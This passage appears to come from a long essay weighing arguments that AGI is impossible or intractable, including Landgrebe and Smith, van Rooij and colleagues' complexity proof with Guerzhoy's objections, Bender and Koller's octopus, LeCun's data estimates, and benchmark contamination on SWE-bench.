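A fairer objection is that an LLM trains on far more words than any child hears. But this is evidence about how efficiently current methods learn, and it leaves open what other machines could do.

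### Could a computer represent or simulate a mind?

Some defenders of AGI appeal to the universal approximation theorem. It concerns neural networks with a single layer of units between input and output. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε, however small, there is such a network g with

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network comes as close to it as anyone could want.

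Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers only a bounded region, while new situations keep arising. And it assumes a fixed function, but they think intelligence isn't one. The first objection is enough to refute the claim that the theorem proves AGI is achievable. The third is weaker, because a fixed function with a longer input can produce changing responses. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time, but a fixed function can give it if the input also includes that day's news.

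Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis says that a simple idealised computer, the Turing machine, can compute anything that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, on which a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, a closed system evolves according to

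state at time t = e^(−iHt/ħ) × state at the start,

where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy, i is the square root of −1 and ħ is a constant of nature. A brain is a finite physical system, so by this principle a computer could simulate one.

Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the principle is a conjecture. They add that using the equation would require H and the starting state for roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and for the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information. This is a very good reason to think that nobody will build an AGI this way. Finally, they object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory and could not forecast an open world. But no human can forecast an open world either, and an exact simulation of a person, connected to the same surroundings, would handle new situations about as well as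 the person would. That would satisfy the book's definition of AGI, which requires a degree of adequacy "at least similar to that of human beings".

### Impossible, or only very difficult?

The book says that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons and compares it to a perpetual motion machine. One of its examples of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

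Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. He distinguishes between an "epistemic cannot", meaning that no known mathematics can model complex systems, and a "logical cannot", meaning that no mathematics ever could. The book's evidence is a long survey of methods that fall short, which supports only the first. For the second, the book relies partly on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought that the necessary advance would never come. Rapaport replies that early humans could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. The 2026 paper doesn't close this gap, because it offers only a forecast that the human mind will be unable to create the required mathematics, even with the help of optimisation algorithms.

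Rapaport also argues that AGI would not need a perfect model, since people drive cars and hold conversations using very incomplete ones. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection and ask for models that are "synoptic and adequate", which Simon takes to mean accurate enough for the task at hand. That requirement is more reasonable, but it makes premise 4 a claim about how good approximations can get, which somebody has to check task by task. Simon mentions NASA's asteroid missions. NASA steers spacecraft accurately enough to hit an asteroid, even though exact solutions are unavailable for most problems involving three bodies that attract each other.

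Conversation is much harder to model than an orbit, and Landgrebe and Smith made it a central test in their book. They called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and they expected inadequate models to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. LLMs still make mistakes, but they regularly explain puns and recognise emergencies. In *Your Book Review* (2023), published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader already thought that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning. Landgrebe and Smith can deny that this is mastery, but approximate models can do much more than their argument suggested.

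### Matching a mind without copying it

Premise 2, that AGI requires emulating the human brain, may be the weakest. Rapaport distinguishes simulation (getting the same results by any method) from emulation (reproducing the process in detail). AGI needs only simulation. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who concludes that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

Simon makes a related distinction between copying an individual and producing another member of the same kind. Forecasters cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who hopes to survive by uploading their mind to a computer might need an accurate copy of that particular mind, but an AGI would not have to be a copy of anyone.

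*Your Book Review* gives the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped all the connections between them, but in 2023 they still could not model its behaviour. This is good evidence that emulating brains is extremely difficult. It is also evidence against premise 2, because engineers had by then built programs that translate, write software and beat the world's best Go players, even though they could not emulate a worm.

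Another objection is that a simulated mind would lack real understanding, however well it performed. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a partial emulation of a mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. A simulated storm does not make anyone wet. Rapaport thinks cognition is more like a calculation, which gives a real answer even when it is simulated.

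### Benchmarks and leaked answers

Landgrebe and Smith think people who cannot show in theory that AGI is possible fall back on benchmark scores. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. For example, some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result.

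Their main evidence is OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems audited. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that required details a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the problem description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other faults. The auditors chose problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. They found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500.

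Unlike these flaws, contamination raises scores, and the evidence for it is strong. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Given only another problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its solution, including line numbers.

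Landgrebe and Smith contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark designed to limit contamination. They concede that some of the gap reflects difficulty. The 23% also dates from SWE-bench Pro's release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The same audit estimated that about 30% of those problems were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of the broken problems had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, so the 80.3% may be inflated as well.

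Contamination requires an existing answer that could leak into the training data, so it cannot explain how AI systems solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Their training data did include methods that earlier mathematicians had developed, but human mathematicians learn from the same literature.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will not cope with unfamiliar token sequences. Taken literally, this is wrong, because language models routinely cope with them. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 sequences of just 20 tokens, so nearly every long passage a model reads or writes is new. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail in new kinds of situations. Mathematics tests this only in part, because its rules are fixed.

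### Uses that no list can contain

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reach a similar conclusion from biology. They argue from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an organism's surroundings present as it pursues its goals. A brick can prop a door open, crack a nut or stop papers from blowing away, and nobody could list all its possible uses in advance. They infer that no algorithm can handle such uses, so a computer, even one inside a robot, cannot discover new ones as organisms do.

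The inference from "no list" to "no algorithm" is weak. Nobody could list every multiplication problem either, but a short procedure solves them all. Roli and colleagues could answer that multiplication problems have a common form, unlike the uses of a brick. But a program doesn't need the complete set of uses, because it can generate one, try it and check whether the result brings it closer to its goal. A participant in an online discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, likewise asked why a system that learns would need a predefined list. Another disputed the paper's claim that an algorithm's actions never come from its own internal history, since a trained network's parameters record what it has learned.

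Roli and colleagues apply their argument even to mathematics. They describe a riddle that looks like algebra but is solved by counting the closed loops in the printed digits. They say that such a change of perspective is an insight, and that insight "is not algorithmic". But algorithms have now proved theorems that had defeated human mathematicians for generations, so either those proofs needed no insight or an algorithm can supply it.

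Their point about goals is stronger. An organism has to maintain and repair itself, and these needs give it goals of its own. Today's AI agents mostly pursue goals that people give them. Roli and colleagues adopt a definition of general intelligence that includes setting one's own goals, which definitions based on performance usually leave out. They also accept that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities" without being AGI in their sense, so someone who defines AGI by performance could agree with much of what they say.

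A later paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, develops the argument by considering how an organism picks out what is relevant in a situation. It concludes that no algorithm can fully capture this process. But an incomplete version might be enough for AGI, since people also often overlook what is relevant.

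## The claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith compared AGI to the halting problem but offered no comparable proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claim to prove a different thesis, that no machine-learning method, present or future, can feasibly find a program that behaves as people do, or even one that comes close. They accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, so that such a program exists, and that a computer could run it quickly. Their thesis is broader than the claim that current methods won't lead to AGI, and narrower than the claim that AGI is impossible.

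The paper calls human-like AI within the next few decades "astronomically unlikely". Van Rooij went further in Computable, a Dutch-language technology magazine, and called AGI with human-level cognition impossible.

### What "intractable" means

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size n of the input. They call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning roughly n^c steps for some fixed number c. If a method needs n² steps, an input of size 100 takes 10,000 steps. If it needs 2^n steps, the same input takes about 10^30, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years.

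The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. One example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking one setting is quick, but 100 variables have 2^100 settings. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

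NP-hardness describes the worst case. A method counts as a solution only if it works on every input, so an NP-hard problem can have many easy instances. For example, SAT is NP-hard, but every formula whose clauses contain at most two variables each (2-SAT) can be solved quickly.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who trains an AI on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D and can use any learning method. She has to produce a program A that fits into K bits of memory and satisfies

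Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the subset that would be human-like in situation s. Random guessing therefore succeeds with probability |B_s| / |B|, and A has to beat that by ε(n). Her method only has to succeed with probability at least δ(n), so it may fail most of the time. Both ε and δ may shrink as n grows, as long as each stays above 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large.

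This requirement is very weak. With n = 100, d = 2 and two possible behaviours, one of them right, a program that chooses correctly in 50.01% of situations would meet it, and the method would need to produce such a program only once in 10,000 attempts. Dr Ingenia's data also contain no errors or sampling bias, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers have a harder task, so if hers is intractable, theirs must be too.

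### The reduction

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a size limit k and examples that each pair an n-bit string x with a single bit y. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of size k or less predicts y from x perfectly, or no program that small does noticeably better than a coin toss.

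The cases are almost as different as they could be, but Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that telling them apart is NP-hard. His proof uses random choices, so concluding that the problem is intractable requires a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that fast algorithms cannot solve all NP problems even if they can make random choices and occasionally err. This assumption is also widely believed but unproven.

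The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some fast method M solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings x as situations and its bits y as behaviours, and set K = k.
3. Run M on examples from this instance to get a program A.
4. Try A on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program.
6. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

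If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some probability of producing a program that beats chance, so running M enough times will almost certainly produce one. If that probability is 1 in 100, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is below 1 in 20,000. If no small program beats chance, M cannot produce one, and testing on enough fresh examples will reveal whether a program was merely lucky. Every step is fast, so M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, M cannot exist.

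### Why a huge number of possibilities can still be easy

The number of possible behaviours alone might seem to make human behaviour hard to learn. Ten bits can describe 2^10 = 1,024 situations. If each allows two responses, a complete behaviour is a table of 1,024 answers, and there are 2^1,024 such tables.

If every table is equally likely, the answers a learner has seen don't help it predict the rest. After seeing the right answers to 1,000 situations, it still has 2^24 tables to choose from, nearly 17 million. For each of the 24 unseen situations, half of those tables give one answer and half give the other.

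Now suppose that the behaviour has some structure. Say that only certain bits matter, and the response is 1 when an odd number of those bits are 1. This is a parity rule:

b = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀ (mod 2)

where each w is 1 if its bit matters and 0 if it doesn't. Every example now gives an equation for the ten unknown w's. Ten independent equations settle them, and 15 random examples will nearly always contain ten independent ones. The learner can then answer all 1,024 situations correctly.

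This still works with much larger numbers. For 1,000-bit situations there are 2^1,000 parity rules, but slightly more than 1,000 random examples are enough to find the right one. Gaussian elimination, the school method of removing one unknown at a time, finds it in about a billion steps, which takes a laptop around a second.

The amount of data a learner needs is also separate from the computing time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recounts how Blumer and three colleagues worked out the data requirement in 1989. For a given accuracy, the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, even though the simplest version of their method tries every possible rule in turn. There are fewer than 2^(K+1) programs of K bits or less, so the amount of data Dr Ingenia needs grows roughly in proportion to K. Van Rooij and colleagues write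 that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples as well as astronomical time, but the claim about samples does not follow unless K is itself astronomical.

In the "perfect" case of Hirahara's proof, the perfect program also computes a parity rule. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data, and that the hard part is deciding whether the rule can be compressed into a small program. Writing out a parity rule takes about n bits, one for each w, so the hard cases must be those where the size limit is too small for that. If situations are 1,000 bits long, a learner with room for a little over 1,000 bits, plus a fixed overhead, would avoid all the hard cases. The largest current models have many billions of parameters.

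A bigger memory would still not make every behaviour learnable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions that are quick to compute are infeasible to learn from examples, even when the learner may use any efficient program. Van Rooij and colleagues could use this to prove a similar theorem, but the same objection about what the data are would apply.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, raises the objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of situations and human responses, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can draw samples efficiently.

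If D is human behaviour, step 2 of the reduction fails. A method that learns well from human behaviour may be useless on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not contradict Hirahara's theorem. If D can be anything, the reduction works, but "AI-by-Learning", the paper's name for Dr Ingenia's problem, is a misnomer. The problem is then to learn any efficiently computable function from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s to be intractable.

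Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no fact about human behaviour, so its steps stay the same when "AGI" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet". It would then show that learning to classify these images is intractable, yet a neural network did it well in 2012. One could reply that the network only approximated a solution, or that the task may be intractable in some sense that the network's success does not reveal. Guerzhoy therefore adds an obviously easy task, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, and the same reasoning would imply that this is intractable too.

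This is a decisive objection to the paper's main claim. A worst-case theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but van Rooij and colleagues needed to show that all such methods fail on human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares the omission to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-hard, without checking whether the formula belongs to 2-SAT.

It also undermines the claim that the real task is at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's idealised one. Clean data and a low pass mark make her task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every distribution, rather than just one, makes it harder.

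### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy sets out what a valid proof of intractability would need. He doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

A proof that human-like behaviour is intractable to learn would first need to define "human-like" mathematically, because how hard a distribution is to learn depends on which distribution it is. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, but this excludes very little. It still allows data in which the "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way designed to be infeasible to reverse. Human behaviour has far more structure than that. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to have the regularities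 of natural images.

Even if someone defined the target, it would still differ from the goal of AGI, because Dr Ingenia has to reproduce what people do, whereas an AGI has to match what capable people can achieve. A system that proves theorems by methods no mathematician would have tried might fail her test but still count towards AGI on any definition based on performance. A repaired theorem about imitation would therefore leave open whether machines could become generally capable in some other way, such as by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

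A defender of the proof might argue that people can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy has several answers. Human working memory is small, so people use pen and paper for long calculations, and the algorithm may be much easier to learn if the data include the written steps. If the data leave the steps out, the problem may be hard only because someone has hidden the relevant information. Nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, for instance, but that isn't an interesting limit on AI. And if people only ever carry out algorithms already written as code, a learner could find that code in its training data.

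The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But on a particular kind of problem, a suitable bias can determine whether a method succeeds. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. This suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in the frame and still look like a cat. In the parity example, the bias was the assumption that the response follows a parity rule, which made an otherwise hopeless problem easy.

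Nobody knows whether engineers can find a bias good enough for the whole range of human behaviour. Children are some evidence that one exists, though evolution gave them a head start that no engineer has. If one does exist, the obstacle would be finding it, and van Rooij and colleagues' theorem does not measure how hard that is.

Guerzhoy (2026) extends the appeal to evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language, so if producing such organisms is intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no feasible process could create a language user. It answers van Rooij and colleagues less directly, because evolution did not work by imitating samples of human behaviour.

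### The bar that today's systems are supposed to miss

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that today's AI systems must fail to solve the learning problem, because engineers produce them by feasible methods. They conclude that, however much AI improves, it will remain "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations".

But the theorem sets the bar only slightly above chance. A program that printed random strings of letters would almost never give a human-like answer to a greeting or a request for directions, and LLMs usually do. They perform far above chance in an enormous range of situations. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns how difficulty grows with complexity, so success at one level is compatible with failure at higher ones. That is true, but it also means the theorem doesn't imply that today's systems fail.

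They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests do often uncover differences that casual use misses. But applied as a general rule, this would make the claim impossible to refute, because any test an AI passed would count as too lenient.

The theorem has since reached a wider audience in psychology. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, present it as established and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They don't respond to Guerzhoy, whose reply has come out in the same journal as the original theorem. Their wording became more careful between the preprint and the published article. The preprint says AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way, while the published version says they "cannot realistically"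 do so in a reliable way that extends across domains. A footnote in the preprint allows that AI may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks".

The theorem still refutes the argument that a good enough learning method could learn any behaviour from enough examples. Under the usual assumptions, no feasible method can do that. But people who expect AGI soon rarely need such a strong premise, because a method only has to work on the data that engineers use.

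### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues call AI systems that resemble people "decoys". They mean partly that the resemblance is superficial and breaks down under rigorous testing. Without the theorem, this empirical claim needs support from test results.

They also argue that even a good imitation of human behaviour would not explain it, a point that doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest give the example of tide tables. People could predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity was the main cause, and a tide table doesn't explain why the water rises and falls. A digital clock and a mechanical one show the same time by different means. Similarly, many procedures will sort a list of names into the same order, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which procedure someone used.

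Van Rooij and colleagues coin the term "makeism" for the view that building a mind is enough to explain how minds work. They think this view has misled cognitive science since its early days, and they object to researchers who use LLMs as models of human thought or as substitutes for participants in psychological experiments. They would rather use computer science to state theories of the mind precisely and rule out those that would require a brain to do an infeasible amount of computation.

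Their warning is sound. A psychologist who wants to know how people reason has good reason to distrust a machine that merely gives the same answers. An artificial system can still help with explanation, because researchers can alter one part of a neural network and see what changes, which they can seldom do with a person, and the result may suggest a hypothesis to test on people. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can do a person's job has much less reason to care how it gets its answers, just as a ship's captain can use an accurate tide table that doesn't explain the tides.

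## Whether text alone can teach a model what words mean

Van Rooij and colleagues argued that human-like behaviour would take too long to learn, however good the data. An older paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), argues that text lacks what a learner needs to find out what words mean. If this is right, more text and faster computers will not help.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

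Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, such as a request to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A second relation links each expression to its conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. A model that only predicts text is trained on expressions without the intents or conventional meanings paired with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn either relation.

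They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similarly worded messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not help her.

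Searle assumed that his Chinese Room gave perfect answers. Bender and Koller instead claim that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Because this is a claim about performance, their argument is more relevant to AGI. But *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that the claim is weak, because it requires only that some such test exists. If a model passes one test, a defender of the claim can always propose a more sensitive one.

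The argument also needs more support for its step from "text is not meaning" to "text is not enough evidence of meaning". People write that a rope snapped under a heavy load because ropes do that, so a large collection of messages about ropes contains a good deal of evidence about how ropes behave. Bender and Koller accept that form reflects meaning to some extent, but they doubt that this is enough, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The octopus could generalise instead. If it had worked out from thousands of messages how ropes, levers and weights behave, it might say something useful about a catapult it had never come across.

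The evidence from children doesn't quite support the conclusion that text alone is too little to learn meaning from. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Television has pictures as well as speech, so these results suggest that infants need interaction, not that language without pictures is insufficient. A different kind of learner might not need interaction.

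Bender and Koller also discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any translated examples. They admit that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. This reply could explain away any success, as could van Rooij and colleagues' claim that a convincing AI has not been tested critically enough.

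*To Dissect an Octopus* describes what happened with the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), a set of questions that were supposed to require common sense. In 2015 someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." She was largely right, since researchers later found accidental clues in the questions, and systems that scored over 90% did badly on other tests of meaning.

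### Parrots and falling apples

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the best-known phrase in this debate in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They say its text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, in "any model of the world", or in a model of the reader's state of mind. Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

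That is a reason to doubt that the language model intends anything, but it doesn't show that the language model lacks a model of the world. Whether it has one depends on what training produced inside the network, which researchers can investigate directly.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also warn that people read intentions into any fluent text. They mention a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The warning is sensible even if language models do have models of the world.

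The computer scientist Aaronson used the phrase "stochastic parrots" ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and had to add a note for readers who thought he meant it. Stitching text together at random would not produce a correct proof of 17.4 million lines. But the leading models also learn by practising on problems with checkable answers, so the proof doesn't show how much a model could learn from predicting text alone.

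Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued in *The False Promise of ChatGPT* that machine learning only describes and predicts, and does not explain. Someone who drops an apple can describe or predict its fall, but explaining it means saying that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They also argued that machine learning systems learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility", whereas children are born with a grammar that restricts which languages they can learn.

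In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages by training small language models on English and on versions of it altered in unnatural ways, for example by shuffling the words. The models learned real English more efficiently. That is evidence against "equal facility", although it doesn't show that the models learn as children do.

### Models that learn from more than text

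Bender and Koller define a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction". They say their argument does not cover other systems, and a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with photographs or other links to the world.

This exception now covers the leading models. Many of them train on images as well as text, and reinforcement learning adds feedback.

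Bender and Koller's Java example shows why the feedback matters. They imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub but has never seen a program run. They define the meaning of a Java program as the relation between its inputs and outputs, and argue that the model could not learn this relation from the code. They concede that some of the code consists of tests that state what output a program should give for a certain input, which is a weak form of the missing information. A model that writes programs, runs them and learns from the results gets much more of this information, so by Bender and Koller's definition it can learn what Java means.

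Feedback on conversation is less direct. A person who rates an answer as helpful gives the model some information about what the question was for, but the model doesn't observe the person opening the window. So the argument applies only partly to current models, and how much it applies depends on the subject.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun also thinks that text is the wrong material, but he argues from quantity. He repeated the argument in an interview, which 杨 (2026) reported on 30 November in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* for the Chinese technology site DoNews. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. LeCun puts both totals at roughly 100 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion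 bytes) and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is about right:

text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

sight: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child takes in between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much data as the text contains. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun gave a factor of about 50, based on 20 megabytes a second for the optic nerve and 20 terabytes for the text. The lower rate of 2 megabytes a second assumes about a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying one byte a second, as he explained to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*.

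The revision weakens the argument considerably. In 2024 someone could have said that language models had received far too little data. By the new figures, a large model has been trained on about as much data as a four-year-old has seen, so if the model's data is inadequate, the problem must be the kind of data rather than the amount.

Counting bytes is also a poor way to measure what someone could learn. An hour of looking at a parked car sends about 7 gigabytes to the brain but almost no new information. A child can learn from one short sentence that the Earth goes round the Sun, which no child discovers by looking. LeCun has replied that redundancy is useful, because a system that learns by prediction needs data in which one part helps to predict another. That is a good reason to train on video, but text is redundant too, since otherwise next-token prediction would not work.

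Another common reply is that people who are blind from birth become as intelligent as anyone else. This refutes the idea that intelligence requires 115 terabytes of visual data, but not the broader claim that a learner needs some direct contact with the world, because blind children touch things, move around and hear the effects of what they do.

LeCun's best argument is that text leaves out much of what everybody knows, because people seldom write it down. A model may be trained on a great deal of text about quantum mechanics and very little about what happens when someone tilts a cup. But he also tells Manyika that he had hoped a system could learn from predicting video that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. If prediction can reveal the structure behind a video, it may also reveal some of the structure behind a text, though experiments would have to show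 how much.

Even if LeCun is right that text alone is not enough, current methods might still succeed, because developers can add images, video and practice.

### Trying the critics' examples again

Several critics published questions that they expected language models to get wrong. Later models have done well on them, but once a question is on the internet, its answer may end up in a model's training data. Developers may also have corrected particular mistakes. LeCun tells Manyika that experts supply answers for retraining and that a model can still look stupid on a version of the question that nobody covered.

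Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the words "Three plus five equals". None of its five attempts was correct. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They thought the problem was beyond "any pure LM" (language model). They also asked it what someone with only some sticks should do about a bear, and one answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

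*To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen later tried such prompts on GPT-3, the 2020 successor. GPT-3 got the sums right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable advice about bears. It learned only by predicting text, so its correct sums contradict Bender and Koller's prediction. It could not have learned the answers from their paper, because its training data was collected before the paper came out. Sums like three plus five are common on the internet, but OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on three-digit addition. Given some examples, it got about 80% right, and a search of its training data found only 17 of 2,000 such problems.

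The bear question is less conclusive. *To Dissect an Octopus* objects that GPT-3 may have been recalling official advice, whereas the example was meant to test whether the octopus could improvise. Today's chatbots can answer the question without a carefully written prompt, but their training data probably includes Bender and Koller's example.

The essay also questions whether GPT-2's mistakes showed a lack of understanding. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins with a bear attack may well be a comic story. Text is also a biased record of the world, since people write "black sheep" more readily than "white sheep". A model could therefore have learned a fact and still predict text that doesn't match it.

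In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a set of questions for GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and has a cold, so they cannot smell whether it is all right. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. In another, GPT-3 suggested cutting a door in half to get a table into the next room. Current models answer that the juice is harmless and suggest tilting the table or taking off its legs. There is a serious possibility that these answers were in their training data, since the questions have been online, with explanations, for six years.

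Marcus did not think the first improvements on GPT-2 meant much. More than three years after criticizing the model in 2019, he wrote in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that its successors had become more fluent but still failed easy word problems, which he blamed on their lack of world models.

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that if he put an object on a table and pushed the table, anyone would know that the object would move too. He believed that no text explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered such questions easily. OpenAI said that most of its initial training data ended in September 2021, four months before LeCun spoke, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answer from discussions of his remark. But GPT-4 was built to accept images as well as text, so it isn't a clean test of what text alone can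 teach. LeCun's premise was also doubtful, because many stories mention cups on trays, luggage on trolleys and cargo on ships, and a model could infer from these that things usually move with whatever is carrying them.

In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" in The Economist. He and a colleague had asked it about impossible events, and it gave a record time for walking across the English Channel and a date for the Golden Gate Bridge's second journey across Egypt.

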